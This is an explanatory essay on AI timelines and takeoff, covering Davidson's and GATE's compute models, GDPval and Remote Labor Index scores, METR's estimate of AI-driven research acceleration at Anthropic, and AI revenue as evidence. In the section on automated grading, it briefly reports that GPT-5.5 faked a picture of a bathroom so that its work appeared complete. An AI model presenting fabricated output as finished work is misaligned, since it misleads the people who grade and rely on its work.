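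The AI Futures Project raised a different objection in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Its forecasters think trends in test scores are now better evidence than comparisons with the brain about how much computation full automation needs. They extrapolate the length of the longest coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. This method uses data about AI instead of a remote analogy, but the data cover only coding.

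### What later models changed

Davidson's later work focuses on what happens after the gap he measured in 2023. The model in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* starts when AI has fully automated AI research. It has no 20% starting point, so its results can't replace the 2023 probabilities.

The closest successor to Davidson's model is *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy from Epoch AI, which had also programmed Davidson's. Davidson assumed that investment would speed up once AI could automate about 6% of tasks. In GATE, an imaginary planner chooses how much to invest so that people can consume as much as possible over time, and faster growth then pays for more AI. The planner also decides how to divide computation between training better models and running more copies of existing ones.

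The distance is longer in GATE. According to its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), full automation takes 10³⁶·⁵ operations, 10.8 factors of ten more than the 5 × 10²⁵ used in the largest training run at the start of 2025. The model assumes that AI starts to automate new tasks 45% of the way through those 10.8 factors of ten, which leaves 5.9, or an almost million-fold increase in compute. From there, the share of tasks that AI can do rises from 10% to 100%, by about 15 percentage points for each factor of ten.

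This probably overstates the difference from Davidson's four. The figure of 10³⁶·⁵ comes from a 2020 estimate by Cotra that assumed 2020 algorithms, but GATE measures algorithmic progress from 2025, so it appears to leave out five years of progress. At the rate the paper cites, 0.4 factors of ten a year, that is two factors of ten, which would reduce the distance to about 4.8. The 55% is also a guess, and the paper acknowledges that its evidence for it is weak.

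Estimates of speed have risen too. Training computation grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, and the algorithmic progress cited in the paper brings the total to 0.9 orders of magnitude, compared with Davidson's average of 0.5. At 0.9 a year, GATE's longer distance would take 6.6 years (5.9 ÷ 0.9) without any help from AI, which is less than Davidson's eight. The AI Futures Project reports that Davidson's model, updated with newer data, puts full automation in the late 2020s or early 2030s, compared with his original median of 2043. GATE's median settings give 2034.

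GATE's results also suggest that transformative AI may arrive before AI can do 100% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, found that with GATE's default settings, the world economy can grow by more than 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, which would meet Cotra's definition of transformative AI. Going from 20% to 30% of tasks takes about two thirds of an order of magnitude in GATE, or roughly nine months at 0.9 orders of magnitude a year.

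There are strong reasons to doubt that result. The same settings produce economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely, and $25 trillion of AI investment in 2025, about 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate project over several years. When they added obstacles such as uncertain investors and workers who could not change jobs, growth was 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks. Sceptics told them that the model still ignores slow adoption and the need for robots to do physical work. Some AI researchers thought it too conservative, because AI in the model can't improve itself rapidly without more chips. Epoch AI warns in the documentation that GATE's numerical predictions are much less reliable than its general patterns.

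### Where AI stood in December 2026

To apply any of these distances, a forecaster has to know how far AI has come. No test measures the share of cognitive tasks that AI can readily automate, but two come fairly close by testing AI on work that people are paid to do.

OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. Experts compare AI's work with a professional's. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, won or tied on 13.7% of tasks, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans in a wide range*. By December 2025, the score had reached 70.9% with GPT-5.2. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) examines this result alongside sample tasks.

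The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 complete freelance projects, such as architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports a median price of $200 per project and a median completion time of 11.5 hours for the professionals. An AI succeeds on a project only if human judges think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. GPT-5.2 scored 2.5% on this index, compared with 70.9% on GDPval.

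Scores have risen quickly since the test came out in October 2025, when the best was 2.5%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1% for Fable 5. Some of the increase reflects a better setup. The first agents could spend up to $30 on each project, while Fable 5 could spend $150 and had a second AI agent to criticise its drafts. The new setup is a fair test of what AI can do, but it makes the models' own improvement look faster than it was.

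The July figure of 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index is also dated, given how quickly AI changed in 2026. By September, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, was running GDPval tasks with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra took 24 turns per task and Fable 5.1 took 60. These counts help estimate cost but don't measure the quality of the work. The July figure is best treated as a minimum for what the best models could do on the index in December.

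Automated grading could make newer scores misleading. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that matched human judges on older models, but it gave GPT-5.5 17.9% when people gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and a judge had to open the 3D file to notice that the model didn't match the picture.

Neither test score is a direct substitute for Davidson's percentage. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical work, work that requires talking to the client, and work whose results take a long time to judge. It covers 23 of the 64 types of work on the freelance site Upwork. GDPval's tasks are also already defined, whereas much of a real job is finding out what needs doing. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect both scores to rise as AI becomes more useful, but say that even high scores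 would not mean AI could automate whole professions.

The Remote Labor Index can also understate progress, because one serious mistake makes a whole project fail. Davidson's percentage instead counts the smallest separate tasks within a job. If a project had ten steps and AI got each step right 83% of the time, independently of the others, AI would complete only about 16% of projects (0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.16). But Narayanan's point about reliability still applies, so a firm couldn't simply hand over 83% of the steps.

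AI in December 2026 can probably readily automate around 20% of tasks, and may be well past that. If ability rises evenly along Davidson's four factors of ten, each one adds 20 percentage points. AI that can readily automate 40% of tasks then has three factors of ten left instead of four, which at 0.9 a year shortens the remaining time from 4.4 years to 3.3. Neither figure allows for AI's help with research. Uncertainty about the starting point therefore matters less than uncertainty about whether the full distance is two factors of ten or eight.

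Reaching 20% this early would suggest that it takes less training than Davidson expected, which was about 10³² operations with 2020 algorithms. If the growth rates cited in GATE's paper held from 2020 to the end of 2026, the largest training run would be equivalent to only about 3 × 10²⁹ such operations, some 300 times fewer. Current models may make up for some of the shortfall because they can run for longer before answering. Davidson estimated that this could reduce the training needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

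There are two possible explanations for the rest. Full automation may also need much less computation than he thought, in which case the gap is probably short. Or AI may have reached 20% early because many tasks happen to suit it, while full automation still needs 10³⁶ operations. The remaining distance would then be about 6.5 orders of magnitude, which would take about seven years to cover at 0.9 orders of magnitude a year if AI doesn't speed up progress.

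Future results on the Remote Labor Index could help distinguish these two possibilities. If the requirement is low, success should spread quickly to nearly every kind of project. If AI has mostly been succeeding at tasks that suit it, scores should rise and then stall, with AI repeatedly failing at the same kinds of work. The July results were already uneven. The models could finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they still couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it. How long a project took a person did not predict whether AI would fail, so extrapolating task length, as the AI Futures Project does, can't easily settle the question either.

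## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

Davidson's four factors of ten would take 4.4 years at 0.9 factors of ten a year, but only without AI helping with the research. Labs already use their own models to build the next ones, so the true figure should be lower. How much lower depends on the AI research speed-up, which is how many times faster AI progress is because of that help.

AI research is likely to be among the first kinds of work that AI takes over. Most of it happens on computers, and researchers can often check a result by running the code. A lab can use its own model without buying it or getting a regulator's approval, and its staff can use it before customers can. Hospitals and banks lack these advantages, so AI could start improving much faster while most of the economy still works as it did before. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study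 by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, notes that in some economic models, automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

Faster AI research can shorten the gap by bringing forward the date when AI could do all cognitive tasks. The start of the gap is already fixed, because ChatGPT and working coding agents have arrived. Faster research does much less to help firms reorganise, so a gap that ends when world output doubles in a year would shrink by a smaller proportion.

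### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of the speed-up. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate, and it guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

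METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models. The data included scores for unreleased models, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received access to those models.

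The part of the estimate that outsiders can examine uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, so Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Including other developers' models gave an estimate of 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than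 its competitors' models.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that confidential details could help competitors move faster. METR could say what kinds of evidence were missing, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computation between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion.

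The redactions matter most for the 80%, which is a guess by unusually well-informed people that outsiders cannot check. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the acceleration, and thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Its reasons for thinking that AI was the main cause by October 2026 are among the redacted evidence. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

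Lifland and colleagues convert METR's figures into an AI research speed-up of about 1.7. Attributing 80% of the extra 90% in the benchmark estimate to AI gives roughly the same answer (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). The speed-up would be 1.15 if AI caused only half of a 1.3-fold acceleration, and 2.6 if it caused 80% of a threefold one.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below 2x and said the true figure might be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

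### Why researchers speed up more than progress does

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR's own study of programmers, cited in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

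Even if the staff were right, Anthropic would not progress 12 times faster. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers would have to work for AI to double the overall pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see its redacted parts.

Researchers mainly speed up the algorithmic part of effective compute growth. At the rates cited in GATE's paper, training computation adds 0.5 factors of ten a year and algorithms add 0.4. Doubling the total from 0.9 to 1.8 without faster growth in computation would require algorithms to add 1.3, or 3.25 times as much. Cotra's assumptions give 2.5 to 3 times, which Cotra widens to between 2 and 3 because the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

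Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. If labour and computation matter equally, progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times faster. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times.

Using GATE's rates and leaving out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, overall progress speeds up by only about 10% if researchers work 1.5 times faster. It becomes 1.4 times as fast if they work four times faster, and doubles if they work ten times faster. A lab could therefore use AI for nearly everything and still see little change in how quickly its models improve.

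### The AI Futures Project's model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the automation of AI research into three stages. The first ends with an "automated coder", AI so useful that a lab would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second ends with a superhuman AI researcher. The third runs from there to top-expert-dominating AI and superintelligence.

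In the model, better coding lets a lab set up experiments faster, but the lab still has to run them on a limited supply of chips, so further improvements in coding help less and less. Better research taste, which is skill at choosing what to investigate, selecting experiments and learning from the results, lets the lab learn more from experiments on the same number of chips. In the fastest scenarios, AI's research taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and each doubling of ability takes less time than the last.

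The original model used the length of coding tasks that AI can complete to date the automated coder. In August 2026 the forecasters added a method based on coding speed-up. A speed-up of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they extrapolate the amount above 1. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster among them who expects the fastest progress, gave these median estimates:

- AI currently makes programmers at the labs 2 times as fast, which is 1 above the starting point.
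- The amount above 1 doubles every five months.
- An automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20, which is 19 above 1.

Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. If the doubling time were 3.5 months, the date would be November 2027. If today's speed-up were only 1.2, the date would be about May 2029. So even a large difference in estimates of how much AI helps now changes the date by only a year, as long as the growth continues.

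The growth rate is based partly on staff surveys, in which the reported speed-up rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The forecasters accept that staff probably exaggerate, but argue that the growth would still be rapid unless staff began to exaggerate much more over those months, which is possible when a company's new model is causing excitement. A third method, based on AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates.

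Their median dates for an automated coder moved earlier throughout the year:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025–26 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Not given |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Not given |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

In April's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained that AI had improved at coding faster than they expected. Kokotajlo had previously thought an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he reduced the task length to one year.

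In November, Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts much more. All of them now thought a superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone than an automated coder, would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. In August, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change. Even in their most aggressive August forecast, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November.

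Several calculations support the new date. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating staff reports of how much faster they work gives mid-2028, and extrapolating Anthropic's figures for the share of its research done by AI gives late 2027. The forecasters also kept only the runs of their full model that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November, which gives a median of February 2027. The date is later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

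The agreement among these results is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them depend on data from Anthropic or on METR's guess about AI's share. The full model had also just made a bad prediction that its authors couldn't fully explain. When they published it in December 2025, it put full coding automation three to five years later than their previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would help less before then. That assumption now looks wrong, but forecasts that move by years in each direction within about eighteen months should have wide error bars.

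### Evidence for a smaller speed-up

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's page of short posts that dates from 2024, offers a different explanation for METR's result. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. AI agents were too weak then to have caused the speed-up. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so the company may simply have got the same benefit later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

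This explanation fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025, and it would help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers are included. It conflicts with METR's guess about the *current* cause, but the evidence for that guess is missing. If reasoning training was the cause, Anthropic's pace of progress should stay roughly steady in 2027, as OpenAI's did after its jump, but it should rise again if AI is speeding up its own development.

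Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI has made researchers faster but thinks METR attributes too much of the acceleration to it. Faster researchers can test more ideas, so a lab has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Counting that extra computation separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half, which would put the speed-up below about 1.5. METR's finding about training computation doesn't rule this out, because labs also use chips to test ideas. For estimating the gap, AI's exact share matters less than whether Anthropic can keep adding chips at that rate.

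### Computing power and slow experiments

One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. But they still have to wait for results. If an experiment takes two days to program and five to run, eliminating the programming time makes it only 1.4 times faster (7 ÷ 5). Running more experiments at once helps if the lab has enough chips and doesn't need the result of one to design the next.

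Thomas Kwa's February 2026 model, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, gives these limits a large role. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa built it partly because changing one assumption about coding tasks could shift the larger model's forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

Kwa assumes that automating a share x of research tasks multiplies the effect of human labour by 1/(1 − x), the lower end of Davidson's range, so automating 99% of tasks multiplies it by 100. But labour contributes much less than computation does. With Kwa's ranges for the inputs, multiplying labour by 100 while computing power stays fixed makes research only about 1.6 to 5 times as productive.

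The model, which is older than METR's assessment, gives a median date of 2032 for 99% automation, five years later than the November forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher. The two dates aren't directly comparable, because Kwa deliberately assumes that AI never fully automates the work. Even with that assumption, the model predicts 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035, because computing power keeps growing too. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. On this account, slow experiments delay the end of the gap by years rather than decades.

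*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks a doubling without a computing bottleneck rules out economists' strongest claims about such bottlenecks, but not the more plausible claim that they will start to matter later. Some algorithms may also work only in larger models, which labs can't train without more chips. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research much sooner than before, but is only moderately more confident that progress will keep accelerating afterwards.

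### How much shorter the gap gets

Suppose AI that could do all cognitive tasks would take three years to develop at the 2024–25 pace, without help from AI. If AI made progress 1.7 times as fast throughout, developing it would take about 1.8 years (3 ÷ 1.7).

If the pace also doubles every year, starting from 1.7, the wait is about 1.2 years. Progress in the first year would equal about 2.45 years at the old pace. The remaining 0.55 takes only about two months, because by then AI is improving more than 3.4 times as fast as it used to. In general, if the remaining distance is D years at the old pace and the speed-up is now s:

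years = log₂(1 + D × ln 2 ÷ s)

A yearly doubling is not an extreme assumption if the speed-up really rose from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November. At that rate, 42% in six months, it would double in a year. But both figures are very uncertain, and a chip shortage could end the trend.

| Years needed at the old pace | Constant speed-up of 1.3 | Constant speed-up of 1.7 | Speed-up of 1.7, doubling yearly |
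|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 1.9 |

Whether the speed-up keeps growing hardly matters if AI is already close to full automation. But a wait that would be seven years without any speed-up falls to 4.1 years with a constant speed-up and 1.9 years with a growing one. So for someone who thinks full automation is far off, the trend in the speed-up matters more than its current size.

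METR's figure also applies to well-specified tasks at one company. AI may be improving more slowly at work whose results are hard to grade. If so, dividing the whole distance by 1.7 underestimates the wait, because the last tasks to be automated are likely to be hard to grade.

A more basic mistake is to count AI's help twice. Davidson's 2023 median of about three years already includes that help, as do the AI Futures Project's dates, so dividing them by 1.7 would be wrong. The calculation works for estimates that leave out AI's help. For example, covering three factors of ten at 0.9 a year would take 3.3 years, or 1.9 years with a constant speed-up of 1.7. The yearly growth rate must also come from before the acceleration, because a rate measured at Anthropic in 2026 would already include whatever help AI was giving.

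## Reading AI revenue as evidence

Customer payments are one of the earliest economic signs of how useful AI is. An employer may need years to reorganise work around AI, but it starts paying as soon as the product seems worth the price, and the seller records the revenue within weeks. A payment is also stronger evidence than a survey answer, because the customer has to spend money.

AI revenue is still too small to affect output statistics. By autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning about $130 billion a year, roughly $100 billion more than at the end of 2025. Even if all of that increase were new output, it would add only 0.1 percentage points to the growth of a world economy worth roughly $100 trillion.

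Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness. It leaves out everything people do with free products, and a customer who saves $1,000 with a $20 subscription adds only $20. It also counts subscriptions that nobody uses.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

AI companies usually announce run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI newsletter, adds together the figures for OpenAI and Anthropic. The total tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. Using the total avoids counting a customer's switch from OpenAI to Anthropic as growth in AI, though customers who switch to Google still drop out of the total.

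| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | $1 billion | $7 billion |
| End of 2025 | $20 billion | $9 billion | About $30 billion |
| August 2026 | Over $40 billion | $65 billion (end of July) | $105 billion |
| Latest | About $50 billion (end of November) | $81 billion (end of October) | About $131 billion |

Anthropic's latest revenue figure comes from the documents it filed before selling shares to the public in November. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, explains that Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds 12 times one month of subscriptions.

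OpenAI is still private, so the best available figure comes from the press. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected. The September figure is supported by an October Reuters report, carried by KSL as *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, that OpenAI told investors it was almost $50 billion. All of these numbers come from unnamed sources.

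Many articles from September give $70 billion instead. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) attributes the difference to how sales through cloud companies are counted. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for Anthropic's AI, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. The $70 billion was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, for investors who wanted to compare the two companies. The drop from September's $70 billion to November's $50 billion therefore reflects a difference in accounting rather than a fall in revenue.

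By Anthropic's method, the two companies' total is about $150 billion, provided OpenAI's sales through cloud companies haven't changed much since September. The restated figure is easy to confuse with OpenAI's *forecast* that its run rate would reach $70 billion by the end of the year, reported in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026). That would require 40% growth in a month, from $50 billion at the end of November.

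A fast-growing company's run-rate revenue is also much higher than the revenue it has booked. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of about $9 billion but booked less than $4.6 billion that year, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). The gap is mostly due to lower revenue earlier in the year. A company whose revenue triples steadily over a year books only about 61% of its final run rate. Anthropic booked $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion.

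Short windows also make growth look erratic. Anthropic's run rate rose by about 9% over August and September combined, then by 14% in October. Sustained for a year, the first pace would multiply revenue by 1.7 and the second by nearly five. Anthropic warns that the run rate can swing with holidays.

### Christiano's argument from revenue

In 2023 Christiano proposed using AI's yearly revenue to test the sudden view of takeoff against the gradual one. The two sides mostly agree that growth will eventually be explosive, so he asked how much AI would earn per year before it could double world output annually. On his gradual view it would earn tens of trillions of dollars, and on the sudden view less, though he didn't know how much less.

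He therefore spread the sudden view's prediction evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between $10 million, which a team of ten might earn, and $10 trillion. Each of the six tenfold steps in that range gets a sixth of the probability. When AI revenue passes a step and growth has not exploded, that sixth is ruled out.

The gradual view predicted that revenue would pass every step, so it loses nothing. The odds in its favour rise by a factor of one divided by the share of the sudden view's probability that remains:

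factor = 6 ÷ log₁₀($10 trillion ÷ yearly revenue)

| Yearly revenue | Upper limit | Steps ruled out | Probability left | Factor in favour of the gradual view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 trillion | 2 of 6 | 67% | 1.5 |
| $100 billion | $10 trillion | 4 of 6 | 33% | 3 |
| $150 billion | $10 trillion | 4.2 of 6 | 30% | 3.3 |
| $150 billion | $100 trillion | 4.2 of 7 | 40% | 2.5 |

Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely would now give the gradual one 77% (3.3 ÷ 4.3), or 71% with the higher limit. Christiano offered that limit as a more generous version because AI could earn up to about $100 trillion a year without strictly settling the question. All the factors apply to the initial odds, so someone who already multiplied theirs by 1.5 in 2023 should multiply them by only another 2.2 today.

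The choice of accounting method hardly matters on this scale. Using $131 billion instead of $150 billion gives a factor of 3.2, and using the research firm Exponential View's estimate of nearly $200 billion for the whole generative AI market gives 3.5. Christiano thought the cost of running AI might be a better measure than revenue, however, because a company's internal use of its own AI generates no revenue.

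He guessed in 2023 that revenue from large general-purpose models would be around $1 billion that year and would reach $10 billion in two or three years, if not sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic passed $10 billion during 2025.

One objection is that no amount of revenue could count in favour of the sudden view. Christiano accepted this, but it is not unfair. If one person expects the world to end at midnight and another expects it to end at a random moment before then, each hour the world survives makes the second person less likely to be right.

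### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects a fast takeoff, said that Christiano had attributed claims to him that he had not made. Byrnes thinks transformative AI will have to be importantly different from today's language models, so his view of how suddenly it will arrive implies nothing about how much language models will earn before then. He compared his view to the law of conservation of energy, which can't be used to predict how quickly tritium decays and isn't considered flawed for that reason.

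Byrnes would predict language models' revenue from what they can do and how large the markets are. Translation alone was supposedly worth $60 billion a year, and tourists were already using bad machine translation in the 1990s. He argued that it was therefore always obvious that AI could earn $1 billion without being anywhere near transformative. In his view, the controversial part of Christiano's position was that AI would go on to earn something like $100 trillion, and passing $1 billion was almost no evidence for that.

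Christiano answered that Byrnes's view implied a prediction. If language models transform the world first, he argued, then takeoff will have been gradual, and the later kind of AI will matter much less. Anyone who expects a sudden takeoff must therefore believe that language models won't transform the world. Byrnes suggested that their impact might level off at about that of cars or the internet. Christiano asked exactly where it would level off, and what principle would allow AI to earn $1 trillion but not $10 trillion. He exempted one version of the sudden-takeoff view, in which transformative AI comes so soon that weaker AI has no time to earn much.

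He also said the evidence had moved him from 25% to 50% on a related question, whether scaling up deep learning would soon transform the world. He had not found it obvious in advance that a model trained to imitate people could handle customer support or write useful code. Byrnes agreed that anyone surprised by those abilities should update, but didn't see what the revenue figure added after that.

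Byrnes is right that the factor of 3.3 depends on a prediction he never made. Suppose the sudden view had always been compatible with AI earning $100 billion, with its probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from there to $10 trillion. Revenue of $150 billion would then favour the gradual view by a factor of only 1.1.

But the two sides can agree on how to interpret future revenue even if they disagree about the past. If revenue grows from $150 billion to $1.5 trillion without an explosion, the odds shift by a further factor of 2.2 in both versions, because that shift depends only on how far revenue is from the upper limit. Christiano's challenge also gets harder to answer as revenue rises. A limit of $10 trillion needs no special defence when AI revenue is $1 billion, but anyone who still expects a limit when it is $5 trillion should be able to explain what will stop the growth.

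The version Christiano exempted matters more now than it did in 2023. If revenue triples every year, OpenAI and Anthropic will need about four years to get from $131 billion to $10 trillion. Christiano's November estimates leave a real chance of superintelligence within one year. If superintelligence came that soon and could quickly make the economy double every year, AI revenue would still be in the hundreds of billions when it arrived, as the sudden view predicts. For anyone who expects transformative AI within about two years, high revenue today is therefore weak evidence of a long period of broadly useful AI beforehand.

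### Better models or wider use

You and Bye ask whether revenue is growing because the models are getting better or because more people are using them. Growth from better models can continue as long as the models improve, but growth from wider use usually slows after a few years, when most of the likely customers have signed up. The two can also combine, if each big improvement opens a new market that takes a few years to fill.

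Coding agents may be one such market. You and Bye think the 2026 acceleration could be temporary, caused by the jump in coding agents in late 2025. ChatGPT had a similar effect. Before its release, OpenAI earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year from GPT-3. Revenue then grew more than tenfold, to $1 billion a year in 2023, and growth slowed to threefold in 2024. How long the present surge lasts depends on whether AI soon crosses another threshold, such as running large projects or automating office work outside programming.

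Census data suggest that new firms signing up explain only a small part of the growth. The share of American firms using AI rose about 1.4-fold in the year to November 2026, while the two companies' revenue rose more than fourfold in less time. The comparison is loose because the revenue is worldwide and includes consumers, but existing customers are clearly spending much more. This could be because the models improved or because customers' staff found more uses for them.

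We can't settle the same question from Anthropic's customer numbers either. Its third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier, and the number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year also rose about 12-fold, to more than 11,900. Some of those customers were new, while others had previously paid less than $100,000.

OpenAI's flat revenue in autumn is weak evidence that revenue depends on better models. The Wall Street Journal's sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, and Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, adds that customers had not increased their spending. But GPT-6.2 came out only in mid-November, so it can't explain October's flat revenue. Competition is at least as good an explanation, because Anthropic was still growing and Google was taking market share. Business customers were not obviously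 losing interest either, since OpenAI told Fortune that its run rate from them had doubled in the third quarter.

To show how extreme the current pace of revenue growth is, You and Bye extrapolate it. Revenue that triples every year grows about tenfold every two years. Starting from $100 billion, it would reach $1 trillion after two years, $10 trillion after four and $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, after six. They call this extrapolation very naive and don't offer it as a forecast. They argue that within six years either growth will slow or AI will have reshaped the whole economy.

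Growth has already slowed somewhat. Between the end of 2025 and August 2026, the two companies' total grew at a rate of roughly sevenfold a year. Over the next three months it rose by only a quarter, or about 2.4-fold a year. The table starts from the latest total of $131 billion and shows how much the growth rate matters.

| Yearly growth | Years to $1 trillion | Years to $10 trillion | Years to $100 trillion |
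|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.8 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 2.4-fold | 2.3 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| 2-fold | 2.9 | 6.3 | 9.6 |
| 1.5-fold | 5.0 | 10.7 | 16.4 |

The right-hand column should not be taken literally, because a company's revenue includes money it passes on to suppliers, whereas GDP counts each product only once. The left-hand column is more useful, since even if AI revenue only doubled each year, the industry would reach a trillion dollars before 2030.

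You and Bye also expect that if the models keep improving and the two companies' combined revenue passes $300 billion by August 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry, even if the models never improve after that. At the pace of the last three months, the companies' combined revenue would be about $250 billion by then.

### Using revenue to date coding automation

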